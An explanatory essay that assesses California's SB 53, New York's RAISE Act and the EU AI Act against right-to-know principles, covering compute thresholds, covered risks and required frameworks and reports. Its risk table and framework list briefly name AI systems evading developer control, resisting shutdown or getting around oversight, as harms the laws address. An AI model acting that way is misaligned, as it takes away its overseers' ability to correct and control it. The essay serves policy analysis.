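# Frontier AI transparency laws and the public's right to know about catastrophic risk

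## What a right to know requires, and the three laws judged by it

Frontier AI transparency laws require the companies that build the most capable AI models to disclose how they handle the risk that a model will contribute to a catastrophe, such as a biological attack or a loss of human control. California enacted the Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act (SB 53) in September 2025, and New York followed with the Responsible AI Safety and Education Act (RAISE Act). The European Union's AI Act, a much broader regulation, includes comparable duties, which a voluntary Code of Practice describes in detail. Under all three laws, some information goes to the public, some goes to officials in confidence, and some stays within the company.

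Both US statutes apply to frontier models, which are foundation models trained with more than 10^26 computing operations. A foundation model is trained on broad data, produces general output and has many possible uses. California counts later fine-tuning and reinforcement learning towards the computing threshold. The AI Act uses the term "general-purpose AI models with systemic risk" for a somewhat wider group.

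Much of what the public learns about such models comes from system cards, also known as model cards, in which developers describe a new model's capabilities, the tests it went through and its safeguards. Companies published these voluntarily before any statute required them, and SB 53 lets a developer include the contents of its mandatory transparency report in the card. Cards differ greatly in depth. The California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's *SB 53 (Wiener)* (2025), an analysis for legislators, warned that these differences can create a false impression that some models are safer than others.

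### Where the idea comes from

A right to know is the claim that people exposed to a hazard are entitled to information about it, whether or not the party creating the hazard wants to tell them. The best-known American law based on this right followed two chemical accidents. In December 1984, methyl isocyanate escaped from a Union Carbide plant in Bhopal, India, and killed thousands of people. About six months later, a similar accident happened at Institute, West Virginia. According to the US Environmental Protection Agency fact sheet *The Emergency Planning and Community Right-to-Know Act* (2017), the two accidents raised concern about local preparedness and public access to information about hazardous chemicals nearby. Congress passed the Act in 1986.

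The Act deals separately with emergencies and routine pollution. A plant that holds more than a set quantity of an extremely hazardous substance must tell a local planning committee, and it must report a sudden release to local, state and federal officials immediately. For routine pollution, manufacturers above a certain size estimate each year how much of each listed chemical they released to air, land or water, according to the Congressional Research Service's *The Emergency Planning and Community Right-to-Know Act (EPCRA)* (2012). EPA puts the figures into a public database, the Toxics Release Inventory. A company may withhold a chemical's identity as a trade secret, but EPA's *What is EPCRA?* adds that it must substantiate the claim to the agency, and health professionals can still get the name if they need it to treat a patient. Emergency plans, chemical inventories and follow-up notices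 about accidents are open to everyone. Citizens can sue a plant, or the officials responsible, for failing to carry out the Act.

The database's effect surprised even the regulators. *Full Disclosure* (Fung, Graham and Weil, 2007), a study of eighteen disclosure systems, reports that before the first figures came out, executives of some large companies promised cuts of as much as 90 percent, and that reported releases fell by half within ten years. Factories estimate their own releases, so the actual decline may have been different.

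The Aarhus Convention of 1998 turned a similar idea into a treaty, in force since 30 October 2001. The United Nations' *Aarhus Implementation Guide* describes it as the only binding international instrument that gives the public broad rights to environmental information, participation and justice. The treaty's text, reproduced in the UK Foreign and Commonwealth Office's *Convention on Access to Information, Public Participation in Decision-Making* (2005), requires public authorities to answer requests for information, normally within a month, without asking why the person wants it. They may refuse on grounds such as public security or commercial confidentiality, but they must interpret these grounds narrowly and weigh the public interest in disclosure. They cannot use commercial confidentiality to withhold emissions data that matter for protecting the environment. Anyone whose request is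 refused can challenge the decision before a court or another independent body. When a threat to health or the environment is imminent, authorities must immediately share any information they hold that could help people protect themselves.

Most of these duties fall on governments. Under the convention, states need only "encourage" private operators with a significant environmental impact to inform the public. However, states must set up mandatory systems that give public authorities information about hazardous activities, which the public can then request. If a law collects company reports but exempts them from public requests, the information reaches the state but not the public.

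ARTICLE 19's *The Public's Right to Know* (2016), a set of principles from a free-expression organisation in London, goes further. It would apply disclosure law to private bodies that hold information whose release is likely to reduce the risk of harm to interests such as health and the environment. Secrecy must pass a three-part test: the information relates to a legitimate aim, disclosure threatens substantial harm to that aim, and the harm outweighs the public interest in knowing. The principles are not legally binding, although a UN special rapporteur endorsed them in 2000. ARTICLE 19's *International standards* also quotes a 2004 declaration by three international free-expression officials that access to information is a fundamental human right, but the declaration concerns information held by public authorities. Legislatures have extended the idea to information held by companies through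 separate laws for particular hazards.

Fung and colleagues reserve the phrase "right to know" mainly for laws such as the Freedom of Information Act of 1966, which open government records in general so that citizens can hold officials to account. They study what they call targeted transparency, meaning laws that make companies and other organisations publish standardised, comparable facts about particular products or practices for a defined public purpose. Legislators pick facts that people can act on. If the policy works, users understand the new facts and choose differently, and the organisations notice and make their products safer. The chemical laws of the 1980s link the two generations, since they had all the features of targeted transparency and also used the language of rights.

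Whether a disclosure law works depends heavily on its design. After a wave of fatal rollovers involving Ford Explorers with Firestone tyres, Congress required simple star ratings of rollover risk for each new car model. In 2001 thirty models earned only one or two stars; by 2005 only one did. Four years before the rollover law, Congress had required water suppliers to report on contaminants. Those reports used technical terms, did not link the contaminants to health risks, allowed no comparison between towns and could be a year out of date. Fung and colleagues consider them a failure that left some customers worse off, because those customers trusted unsafe water.

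Someone who sees a bad rollover rating can buy a different car, but switching to another chatbot won't protect anyone from a pandemic. Consumer choice therefore does little about catastrophic risk, and the remaining uses of disclosure are political and professional, such as voting, lobbying, research and deciding where to work. This limit hardly matters on the rights view, which holds that people are owed the facts about a danger even when they can do little with them. It matters a lot if disclosure is judged on the targeted view, and a legislator should then ask who will read the documents. Probably few private citizens will. Fifteen years after the Freedom of Information Act passed, businesses made 82 percent of requests, the press 9 percent, and individuals and public interest groups together 1 percent. This is only partly discouraging, because Fung and colleagues also found that the systems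 that improved over time had strong groups representing the users. In practice, the readers will often be journalists, researchers or campaigners acting on the public's behalf.

### Seven tests

Together, these sources suggest seven tests for a law on catastrophic AI risk. No statute or treatise lists them, and another reader of the same material might merge two of them or add a test for cost.

A law has *reach* if its duties cover the activity that creates the hazard and if outsiders can tell who must comply. The water reports did not meet the first condition because they left out anything that entered the water after the filtration plant. They missed lead from old pipes, and the city of Washington went on assuring customers that their water was safe. The second condition draws on SB 53 itself. The statute, which AGORA reproduces online as *California SB 53 September 2025* (2025), directs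 the state's technology department to aim for definitions that parties other than the developer can verify.

*Content* means specific, comparable and intelligible facts. This requirement comes from Fung, Graham and Weil, and the Aarhus Convention includes a version of it when it calls for pollution registers built on standardised reporting. The Toxics Release Inventory gives quantities by factory and by chemical, whereas a company's assurance that it takes emissions seriously would have been of no use to people living nearby.

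*Openness* means that secrecy is a narrow exception which someone can challenge. The sources agree closely on this. ARTICLE 19 calls for a three-part test and independent appeals, Aarhus provides for review by a court or similar body, and the 1986 Act requires companies to substantiate trade-secret claims. The ability to challenge secrecy matters as much as keeping the exception narrow, because a company that judges its own redactions will seldom rule against itself. Both Aarhus and the ARTICLE 19 principles accept security as a legitimate reason for withholding information. After the attacks of September 2001, US agencies removed thousands of pages about accidents and risks from their websites, arguing that terrorists could piece the details together. AI developers can make a comparable argument about biological or cyber capabilities, and some of it is surely right. The test allows that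 argument as long as somebody outside the company can examine it.

On *timing*, information should reach people before they are exposed to a hazard, and immediately in an emergency. Both the 1986 Act and Aarhus impose emergency disclosure duties, though under the 1986 Act the first report goes to officials. The Firestone case is a good argument for disclosure before exposure. Company documents showed that Ford and Firestone had known of a pattern of fatal accidents and had not alerted drivers. The final death toll was 271. When a hazard could kill very many people in a single event, disclosure afterwards has little value for those exposed.

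*Reliability* requires that someone other than the discloser can check the information. The rollover ratings rested on government tests. Enron, by contrast, filed accounts under the oldest and most trusted disclosure system in the United States and collapsed in 2001 after hiding huge losses. This requirement is stricter than the 1986 Act, whose database depends on the factories' own estimates.

*Enforcement* requires real penalties that the public can help to trigger. The 1986 Act has civil, administrative and criminal penalties, and it allows citizen suits. Aarhus requires states to allow members of the public who meet national criteria to challenge breaches of environmental law by private parties or authorities.

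The last requirement is *protection for insiders* who speak. ARTICLE 19 would protect anyone who discloses information they reasonably believe is substantially true and reveals wrongdoing, which it defines to include a serious threat to health or safety. It would also protect disclosures to the media where official channels are unlikely to fix the problem or the threat is imminent. Aarhus forbids penalising people for using the rights it gives them. Insiders probably matter more with AI than with chemicals, because people nearby can see or smell a chemical leak, but the dozen people who ran a test may be the only ones who know that a model behaved dangerously in it.

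Some of these tests conflict. A warning sent within the hour will contain mistakes that a later audit would catch, and the most specific facts about a dangerous capability are often the ones with the strongest reason to be kept secret. A law that falls short on one test may therefore do better on another.

### Officials or the public

One could object that this section judges the laws by an aim they never had. On this view, their main purpose is to inform officials, who can then write better policy and respond to emergencies, and publication is a by-product. *Trust but Verify* (Singer, Ziosi and colleagues, 2026), a Carnegie Endowment report on implementing SB 53, describes the law similarly. It says that policymakers risk entrenching bad rules if they act early and leaving society exposed if they wait, and that SB 53 eases this dilemma by producing evidence for future policy while public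 bodies verify what companies claim. Mariano-Florentino Cuéllar, who co-wrote the report, also co-led the working group whose recommendations shaped the statute, so this reading deserves some weight.

The statute partly supports it. In AGORA's copy, the Legislature's finding on incident reporting mentions only public authorities, which can use prompt reports to monitor risks and respond. But the Legislature also found a need to "alert policymakers and the public to serious risks and harms", and found that mandatory, standardised and objective reporting is required to give "the government and the public" timely and accurate information. It listed public-facing information sharing, along with whistleblower protection, as a key instrument of transparency. *Senator Wiener Expands AI Bill Into Landmark Transparency Measure* (2025), a press release from the bill's author, Senator Scott Wiener,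 likewise put public disclosure of safety protocols ahead of incident reports to the state.

Legislative findings create no enforceable duties, and legislatures use them to state good intentions, but these findings refer to several of the seven tests almost by name. "Standardised" and "objective" correspond to the content test, "timely" to the timing test, and "accurate" to the reliability test.

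The Legislature also acknowledged, in Section 6, that the Act limits the public's constitutional right of access to official records. It reasoned that releasing details from incident reports, assessments of internal use or employees' reports might endanger people or hamper the handling of an incident. That is a reasonable ground for withholding some reports, but a weaker one for exempting all of them. Under ARTICLE 19's principles, officials would have to justify secrecy case by case, according to what a document contains. By the standards of the Aarhus Convention, the need for companies' goodwill would not justify the blanket exemption either. The convention lets authorities protect a third party who supplied information voluntarily, but only if the law could not have compelled it, and SB 53 compels these reports.

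So the objection holds for the confidential reports but not for the published documents. A right to know is one standard among several, and a law could do poorly by it and still be useful to officials. The standard suits California's law because the Legislature itself invoked the public's interest. It also fits New York's law fairly well, since New York borrowed California's publication duties. It fits the European rules less well because they grew out of product regulation.

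### The three laws

Weil, Graham and Fung observe in *Targeting Transparency* that governments turn to disclosure when rules, taxes or subsidies prove impractical. California fits this pattern. In 2024 its Legislature passed SB 1047, also by Senator Wiener, which would have required safety protocols before training, independent audits and the ability to shut a model down. It would also have banned the release of models that posed an unreasonable risk. Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed the bill. In his veto message, which the Assembly committee quotes, he objected that a focus on the largest models "could give the public a false sense of security" and asked for rules with a firmer basis in evidence. He then convened a working group under Cuéllar, the computer scientist Fei-Fei Li and the Berkeley dean Jennifer Tour Chayes. Its final report, the California Report on Frontier AI Policy, came out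 on 17 June 2025. The report endorsed no particular bill but recommended transparency about risks and safeguards, incident reporting and independent evaluation. It cited the tobacco industry as a warning of what happens when companies withhold their own risk research.

Wiener rebuilt SB 53 around those recommendations in July 2025, and the bill then shrank on its way to the final vote. The committee's list of cuts reads like a tour of the seven tests:

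- The independent audits due from 2030 disappeared, which bears on reliability.
- The maximum penalty fell from $10 million to $1 million.
- Risk assessments of models in internal use moved from public disclosure to confidential summaries for the state.
- Contractors lost whistleblower protection.
- The revenue threshold for the heaviest duties rose fivefold, to $500 million.

Newsom signed the pared-down bill on 29 September 2025, and the Act took effect on 1 January 2026. The Future of Privacy Forum's *California's SB 53* calls it the first state statute specifically on frontier AI safety and transparency, and notes that Newsom offered it as a blueprint for other states. New York and Illinois have since taken up similar frameworks, according to Singer and colleagues.

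New York's law began separately from California's. The legislature passed the RAISE Act in June 2025, and Governor Kathy Hochul signed it on 19 December after negotiating a chapter amendment, a follow-up bill that rewrites an act the governor has agreed to sign. She signed the amendment on 27 March 2026. According to *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models* (2026), a summary by the law firm Wiley, the amendment brought the Act closer to California's law. The two now share the same computing and revenue thresholds and much of the language on what developers must publish. The remaining differences include New York's 72-hour deadline for reporting incidents, where California allows 15 days, and a new office in New York's Department of Financial Services that can make rules, possibly including further publication requirements. The Act takes effect on 1 January 2027, so as of December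 2026 no company has had to comply with it.

The European rules are older and have a different legal structure. The AI Act is binding law across the Union, and its duties for providers of general-purpose models have applied since 2 August 2025. The Code of Practice is a voluntary way to show compliance with the Act. Companies that sign it get less paperwork and more legal certainty, while those that decline must comply with the Act in some other way. Thirteen independent experts drafted the Code with input from more than a thousand participants, and the European Commission's *General-Purpose AI Code of Practice now available* (2025) announced the final version on 10 July 2025. The chapters on transparency and copyright are for all providers of general-purpose models, but the chapter on safety and security is relevant only to the few providers of the most advanced ones.

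The duties applied for a year before anyone could enforce them. The AI Office, the part of the Commission that supervises these models, gained enforcement powers on 2 August 2026, at first only over newer models. Providers of models already on the market when the duties began have until 2 August 2027 to comply.

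## Which companies, models and risks the laws reach

Whether a developer owes anyone information under the US laws depends on the computing used to train a model, the developer's revenue, whether the developer has released the model, and the kind of danger involved. The European criteria are broader on almost every point.

### Training compute

The California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 53* (2025) and the New York State Senate's *S. 8828*, the bill that rewrote the RAISE Act, both define the 10^26 threshold in integer or floating-point operations. Each operation is a single step of arithmetic, such as an addition or a multiplication.

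Engineers estimate the total number of training operations with a rule of thumb: 6 × parameters × training tokens. Parameters are the adjustable numbers inside a model, and tokens are the fragments of words it trains on. As a token passes through the model, each parameter takes part in roughly one multiplication and one addition. Working out how to adjust the parameters afterwards takes about four more operations per parameter, which makes six. Many large models use only some of their parameters for any given token, and only those count in the formula.

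Take a model with 400 billion active parameters and 40 trillion training tokens:

6 × (4 × 10^11) × (4 × 10^13) = 9.6 × 10^25 operations

This model is 4 percent below the threshold, so neither US law treats it as a frontier model. If the developer then uses another 5 × 10^24 operations for reinforcement learning, in which the model practises tasks and gets rewarded for success, the total rises to 1.01 × 10^26. The model is then covered, because both laws count later training.

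For a model near the threshold, the way computing is counted can determine whether the laws apply. In reinforcement learning, the model first generates practice answers, at about two operations per parameter per token, and then trains on them at the usual six. If the same model practised on 1.5 trillion tokens, the training alone would bring the total to 9.96 × 10^25, just outside the laws. Adding the generation would bring it to 1.008 × 10^26, just inside. The statutes count computing "for" reinforcement learning, which most naturally means both generation and training, but they aren't explicit. They also don't mention computing used to produce synthetic training data with another model, whereas Recital 111 of the AI Act expressly counts it. The difference matters because a small model can gain a good deal of a larger model's ability by training on its output.

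Computing used for successive updates to the same base model is added together, but the count starts again at zero for a model trained from scratch. A company that lightly fine-tunes somebody else's frontier model does not become a frontier developer, because the definition requires the company itself to have used, or to intend to use, the threshold amount of computing. Because intended use counts, a company can become a frontier developer on the first day of a training run.

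The European threshold is ten times lower and has a different legal effect. Under Article 51 of the AI Act, a general-purpose model trained with more than 10^25 operations is presumed to have "high-impact capabilities", which make it a model with systemic risk. The provider can argue to the Commission that its model is an exception. The Commission can also designate a model below the threshold, based on factors such as benchmark results and the number of business users. The 400-billion-parameter model that neither US law covered before its reinforcement learning would be well above the European threshold.

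### Revenue and other limits on who is covered

A frontier developer counts as large if it and its affiliates had combined gross revenues above $500 million in the preceding calendar year. Only large developers must publish a framework, summarise their risk assessments and report to the state on internal use. Smaller frontier developers must publish a short transparency report with basic facts such as the release date, supported languages and intended uses, and must report critical safety incidents. However, the civil penalties for breaking these duties apply only to large developers.

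The California Assembly Privacy and Consumer Protection Committee (2025) first added a $100 million revenue threshold to SB 53 in July 2025 to avoid overburdening smaller start-ups. New York's RAISE Act originally identified large developers by their computing. The law firm Morrison Foerster's *New York Amends the RAISE Act to Align More Closely with California* explains that an amendment replaced that definition with California's revenue threshold.

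Revenue indicates reasonably well which companies can afford a compliance department, but it is a poor guide to danger. Because investment doesn't count as revenue, a start-up could raise several billion dollars, spend it on a training run far above 10^26 operations, and release the model without publishing a risk assessment. A rich backer's revenue would count only if the backer controlled the start-up. The test uses the previous calendar year's revenue, so a company whose sales take off in January isn't classed as large until the following January. The AI Act has no revenue threshold for models with systemic risk.

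The laws also differ in where they apply and which institutions they exempt. New York's law covers only models developed, deployed or operating at least partly in the state, and it exempts the state's Empire AI consortium and accredited New York colleges and universities doing academic research. SB 53 has no academic exemption and no express geographical limit, so Morrison Foerster thinks it may apply outside California. It does not apply where it strictly conflicts with a developer's contract with a federal agency. This exception could affect models built for defence or intelligence work, which outsiders already know little about.

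Both laws also apply only to developers. CSIS's *Toward a Federal Framework*, a comparison of frontier AI rules by a Washington think tank, notes that the vetoed SB 1047 would have placed obligations on computing providers and auditors too. A cloud company that rents out the chips for a training run knows roughly how much computing the run used. It could corroborate the developer's figure, but neither law requires it to.

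### What counts as deployment

Both US laws define deploying a model as making it available to a third party for use, modification, copying or combination with other software. This covers both paid access through a programming interface and free downloads of the model's weights, the numbers that encode what it has learned. The definition excludes access given primarily for developing or evaluating the model, so a developer can send an unreleased model to outside testers without having to publish a transparency report.

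Limited previews are harder to classify. Suppose a developer gives an unreleased model to twenty banks so that they can search their own software for security flaws. This looks like deployment, because third parties are using the model. But the developer could argue that the primary purpose is to learn how the model performs before a wider release. The statutes don't define "primary purpose", and the developer is the first to judge whether a preview counts as deployment.

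A developer does not have to publish a transparency report for a model it never releases outside the company, however capable the model is. The laws still cover such a model, since catastrophic risk includes risk from a frontier model's development, storage and internal use, and large developers must explain in their frameworks how they manage that risk. But the public gets no document about that model. This gap grows as companies increasingly keep their strongest models for their own research. In Europe the equivalent of release is placing a model on the Union market, and the AI Act's definition of a general-purpose model excludes those used only for research, development or prototyping before that point.

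### Which dangers count

The US laws define a catastrophic risk as a foreseeable and material risk of more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion in property damage, from a single incident. The incident must involve the model doing one of the things on a short list. The Code of Practice has a comparable list of "specified" systemic risks, which every signatory to its safety chapter must assess.

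| | California and New York | EU Code of Practice |
|---|---|---|
| Weapons | Expert-level help in creating or releasing a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon | Enabling chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear attacks or accidents |
| Hacking | A cyberattack that the model carries out without meaningful human oversight | Enabling large-scale, sophisticated cyberattacks |
| Loss of control | The model evades the control of its developer or user | People lose the ability to direct, modify or shut down a model reliably |
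| Other crimes | Conduct without meaningful oversight that would be murder, assault, extortion or theft if a human did it | Not listed separately |
| Manipulation | Not listed | Distorting the beliefs or behaviour of large populations or high-stakes decision-makers |
| Minimum harm | Over 50 deaths or serious injuries, or over $1 billion in property damage, from one incident | No fixed number |

The US definition seems to cover less hacking than the Code does. It applies if a terrorist uses a model's advice to build a biological weapon, even though a human made every decision. It probably doesn't apply if a criminal gang directs a model step by step through an attack on a power grid, because a human supervised the model throughout. Yet the Legislature named "artificial intelligence-enabled hacking" in its findings as one of the malicious uses that concerned it. The Code's wording covers both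 the gang's attack and one by a model acting alone.

The single-incident rule excludes harm that accumulates across separate incidents. If a model helped to steal $100,000 from each of 20,000 people in unconnected frauds, the $2 billion in losses would not meet the definition. Both statutes also exclude lost equity value from property damage, so a fall in share prices, such as in an ordinary market panic, never counts.

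Both statutes also exclude three kinds of risk. The first is risk from lawful activity of the federal government, which removes much military use. The second is harm involving a model and other software, if the model did not materially contribute to it. The third, and the most open to argument, is risk from information that anyone could already find "in a substantially similar form" without using a foundation model. This exclusion makes sense for a chatbot that recites a textbook, which adds little danger, and a developer can't invoke it just because a rival chatbot gives the same answers. But someone trying to make a pathogen may need help finding thirty scattered papers, reconciling them and working out why an experiment failed. Even if every fact in the model's answer is public, the answer itself may not be available anywhere else. A developer that reads the exclusion broadly could leave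 that kind of help out of its assessment.

The AI Act's general definition of systemic risk is much wider than either list. It covers large-scale risks specific to the most capable models, including reasonably foreseeable harm to public health, safety, public security, fundamental rights or society as a whole. Signatories of the Code must therefore look for systemic risks beyond the four it specifies. A European assessment might consider threats to elections or mass discrimination, which the US laws leave out. But the wider definition is also vaguer than a threshold of fifty deaths, which a court can apply. Providers have a lot of room to decide which risks to "society as a whole" are worth assessing.

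### Most Claude models may fall below the line

Legislators wrote the US laws for "the very most advanced" systems, in the words of SB 53's findings, but figures that Anthropic disclosed on 4 December 2026 suggest that the laws' compute threshold misses many of them. Anthropic's chief science officer, Jared Kaplan (2026), stated in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* that most of the company's Claude models released in 2026 used under 10^26 training operations, and that many used considerably less. Some of these models had advanced the frontier of capabilities.

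According to the Chinese technology site IT之家's *Anthropic称今年多数Claude模型训练算力低于10²⁶FLOPs* (2026), Anthropic co-founder Sam McCandlish warned the same day that a threshold of 10^26 operations could miss capable models, and said that it had already left the July 2026 incident involving the model-sharing site Hugging Face outside the rules. The figures appear to include reinforcement learning, based on a clarification cited in *backslashN's Shortform* (2026), a post on the discussion forum LessWrong, so counting that later training would not put more models over the threshold.

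Most of SB 53 does not apply to models below the compute threshold. A developer must publish a transparency report only when it deploys a new or substantially modified frontier model. It must report incidents involving frontier models, but the Act only encourages reports about other foundation models. The summaries of internal-use risk that developers send to Cal OES, California's emergency services office, also cover only frontier models. If Anthropic released a Claude model trained with 8 × 10^25 operations, neither US statute would require it to tell the public about the model's dangers.

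Anthropic itself is harder to exclude from the law than one of its models. A company that has trained a frontier model, or started to, is a frontier developer, and the Act contains no provision for losing that status. A large frontier developer must publish a framework for its frontier models, comply with it, and make no materially false statements about its compliance. SB 53's whistleblower chapter covers more models because it defines catastrophic risk by reference to any foundation model. A covered employee of a frontier developer can therefore make a protected report about a model trained with too little computing power to be covered by the rest of the Act.

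Companies may still publish system cards for models the laws don't cover, as they did before the laws existed. A reader might not notice whether a card is voluntary or mandatory, but the company can shorten, delay or stop publishing a voluntary card without breaking either statute. A misleading claim in a voluntary card may also fall outside the ban on false statements about catastrophic risk, since the definition of that risk refers only to frontier models. If the company falsely claimed to have followed its framework when testing the model, the separate ban on false statements about the framework might still apply.

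### Finding out who is covered

To check whether the law covers a model, an outsider would need to know its active parameters, its training tokens and the computing used for later training. Laboratories usually keep these secret for competitive reasons. Even after Anthropic's disclosure, readers had to guess. Replying to backslashN, another LessWrong user, Vladimir_Nesov, estimated that the Mythos and Fable models might be above the threshold and that several versions of Claude Opus were probably below it. If people who follow the subject closely have to guess, a member of the public cannot know whether a missing report is a violation.

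SB 53 requires a yearly review that could address this. By 1 January 2027, and every year after, California's Department of Technology must recommend whether to update the definitions of frontier model, frontier developer and large frontier developer. It must consider how early a person can tell whether the law will apply, how simple that determination is, and how far outsiders can verify it. It must also consider comparable federal and international thresholds and hear from academics, industry and open-source developers.

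These criteria conflict. A developer can plan its computing before training begins, but outsiders can't see it. Nobody knows a model's capabilities for certain in advance, though outsiders can test them after release. Revenue is easy to check for a publicly traded company but hard to check for a private one. The department can't change the definitions itself, so it reports to the Legislature, which would have to amend the Act. Singer, Ziosi and colleagues treat the choice of which companies to cover as one of the early decisions that will shape California's approach for years.

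California may go further than adjusting a threshold. In November 2026 the Governor announced recommendations for baseline standards that all AI companies would have to follow, with independent testing during training, development and deployment (*Governor Newsom's nation-leading AI safety framework is getting even stronger*, 2026). Read literally, these standards would cover companies below both thresholds and models that no customer has used. The Legislature has not yet enacted them.

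New York will require large frontier developers to register. From 2027 they may not develop, deploy or operate a frontier model in the state without filing a disclosure statement with the new office in the Department of Financial Services. The statement must give the company's names, addresses and three contacts. A private company must also list everyone who owns 5 percent or more of it, and a publicly traded company must list everyone who owns 50 percent or more. The company must renew the statement every two years, or sooner if the information changes materially. The penalty for failing to file is $1,000 a day, or $365,000 a year, which is small compared with these companies' revenues of more than half a billion dollars.

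The office must publish a list of the companies that have filed, without their contact details. The Act does not require it to publish the statements. But the Act doesn't exempt them from New York's freedom of information law, although it exempts incident reports and internal-use assessments, so a journalist could request one, subject to that law's general exceptions. The public will be able to see from the list which companies accept that they are large frontier developers, but not which of their models are covered, because the listed contents include neither models nor computing. The office could fix this without new legislation, because the Act requires the statement to contain "all the information required by the office" and allows the office to consider further publication requirements. Naming each company's frontier models in the list would do more for the reach test than any other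 small change to either US law.

The EU's AI Act requires a provider to notify the Commission within two weeks of a model meeting the 10^25 condition, or of learning that it will. The Commission must publish a list of models with systemic risk and keep it up to date, subject to the protection of trade secrets. Such a list suits the public because it names models as well as companies. However, the Act sets no deadline for the first version, and notification depends on providers honestly calculating whether their models meet the condition.

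### Whether compute is the right measure

There is a good case for a threshold based on compute. A developer knows roughly how much compute it will use before it starts training, so it can prepare to comply. Large training runs are expensive, so the threshold exempts most universities and small firms without anyone having to judge their intentions. A training run that occupies a data centre for months is also harder to overlook than a dangerous capability. A threshold based on capabilities sounds more sensible, but the developer would usually be the first to test for them and would have a reason not to look too hard.

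Compute is a useful proxy for danger only as long as similar amounts of it produce similar capabilities. McCandlish argued that much recent progress came from better algorithms, and that progress could speed up as AI systems take over more of the research, even if training runs grow little. backslashN saw the same problem for proposed international agreements that depend on monitoring large computing clusters, because unmonitored clusters may soon be large enough to matter if frontier models need less compute than people assumed.

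Since June 2026 Anthropic has recommended lowering the threshold for large developers to 10^25 operations. McCandlish expected this to affect Anthropic more than most of its competitors, because the company believes it trains models more efficiently. Anthropic deserves some credit for requesting a rule that would cover more of its own products, though the extra cost would be modest because it already publishes system cards. The change would bring the US threshold level with the European presumption and cover many of the models that are not covered now. But if the computing needed for a given capability fell by two thirds each year, a tenfold cut in the threshold would lose its effect in about two years.

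Kaplan's article discusses another measure, pretraining loss, which shows how well a model predicts text before reinforcement learning. Jakub Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist, had proposed that companies use it, with other measurements, to set common limits on progress. Pretraining loss tracks capability more closely than a count of operations does, but it does not reflect anything a model learns from reinforcement learning. Laboratories also rarely publish it, so outsiders would find it no easier to check than the number of operations.

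A more durable fix would attach the duties to the developer. Once a company qualified as a large frontier developer, it would have to publish a transparency report for each new general-purpose model it released, however little compute the model used. SB 53's whistleblower chapter already works this way, so the change would not be hard to draft. The Legislature could allow shorter reports for small models that raise no concern. Compute would then serve only to identify companies, which is easier because a company has to cross the threshold only once. A new company that trains models very efficiently might still never cross it. The Legislature recognized that possibility in 2025, when it found that models from smaller companies or behind the frontier "may pose significant catastrophic risk" in the future and that further legislation might then be necessary.

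## What must be published and what may be withheld

SB 53 requires large frontier developers to publish two kinds of document. A frontier AI framework describes how the company deals with catastrophic risk in general, and a transparency report covers each new frontier model it releases. New York will require both from January 2027. Companies that follow Europe's Code of Practice write longer and more specific documents, but they send these to the AI Office and publish at most a summary.

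### The framework

SB 53's publication duties are in the California Legislature's *Business and Professions Code section 22757.12*. A large developer must write a framework, publish it "clearly and conspicuously" on its website, and comply with it. The framework has to describe how the company approaches ten topics:

1. using national and international standards and industry best practice
2. setting thresholds for capabilities that could pose a catastrophic risk, and assessing whether a model has reached them
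3. applying safeguards in response to those assessments
4. reviewing the assessments and safeguards before releasing a model or using it extensively inside the company
5. using third parties to assess risks and safeguards
6. updating the framework, and deciding when a modified model needs a new transparency report
7. protecting unreleased model weights from theft or tampering
8. identifying and responding to critical safety incidents
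9. making sure, through internal governance, that all of this happens
10. managing risk from internal use, including from a model that gets around oversight

The list covers most of what a worried reader would ask about, but it names only the topics, without specifying what a company must say about each. For example, a company can describe its approach to outside testing by writing "we engage external experts where we consider it appropriate," or, arguably, by stating that it never uses them.

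The thresholds leave developers just as much discretion. One developer might set its biological threshold at meaningful help for a chemistry student, and another at help that would let a trained virologist build something new. Both frameworks would satisfy the statute, but the two companies could release equally dangerous models and only the first would have to report that its model had crossed its threshold.

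New York's wording is stricter. The New York State Senate's *Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act* requires a framework that "describes in detail how" the developer "handles" the same ten topics. An approach may be only an intention, whereas handling something suggests existing procedures. The Act doesn't define "detail", but New York's attorney general could challenge a framework full of "where appropriate" more easily than California's could. Few companies will want to maintain two versions, so New York's wording may also improve the frameworks published in California.

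Neither law sets a minimum standard of safety. A developer could report that a model gives serious help with biological weapons and still release it without breaching any publication duty, if its own framework allowed the release. Under both laws, a developer commits a violation if it fails to comply with its own framework. This gives companies a reason to keep their frameworks vague, because a precise promise is easier to break.

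The laws contain no common measure, although both legislatures found that "standardized, and objective" disclosures were necessary. There was a reasonable case for letting companies choose their tests, because tests of dangerous capabilities go out of date quickly and developers might train their models to do well on any test named in a statute. The law could still require each company to report the tests it chose in a standard format, stating each test's name, the model's score, how human experts scored, whether the safeguards were switched on, and who ran the test.

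A framework can be more specific even without a common test. The *Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI Models Safety and Security Chapter* (Samwald, Bengio and colleagues, 2025) requires signatories to define measurable risk tiers, including at least one that the model has not yet reached. The framework must describe the safeguards each tier would require and estimate when the company will have a model that exceeds the highest tier its existing models have reached. A right to know is supposed to provide this kind of early warning, but the company gives the full framework only to the AI Office, within five business days of approving it.

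### Reviews and changes

A large developer in either state must review its framework at least once a year. It doesn't have to publish the review, so the public may not hear about one that leads to no changes. If the developer makes a material change, it must publish the new version and a justification within 30 days.

The 30-day period for disclosing a change to a framework appears to start when the company makes the change. A company could loosen a threshold on 1 March, release a model under the looser rule on 2 March, and wait until 31 March to publish and explain the change. The transparency report published with the model would have to summarise assessments made under the framework, so an attentive reader might notice a discrepancy, but only the old framework would be available for comparison until 31 March.

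The statutes set no standard for the justification, so "Our competitors have released similar models" would count as one. They also don't require developers to keep old versions online, so readers who want to see exactly what changed may need a copy that someone else saved. The Code requires a changelog with a version number and a date. Publishing the same in the United States would cost companies almost nothing.

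### The transparency report

Every frontier developer must publish a report before or when it deploys a new frontier model or a substantially modified version of an existing one. The report must include the developer's website address, a way to contact the developer, the model's release date, the languages it supports, the kinds of output it produces (such as text or images), its intended uses, and any general restrictions on use. None of these items is about danger, although a restriction on use may indicate one.

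Large developers must add four summaries:

- the catastrophic risk assessments they carried out under their framework
- the results of those assessments
- the extent to which third-party evaluators took part
- other steps they took to fulfil the framework for this model

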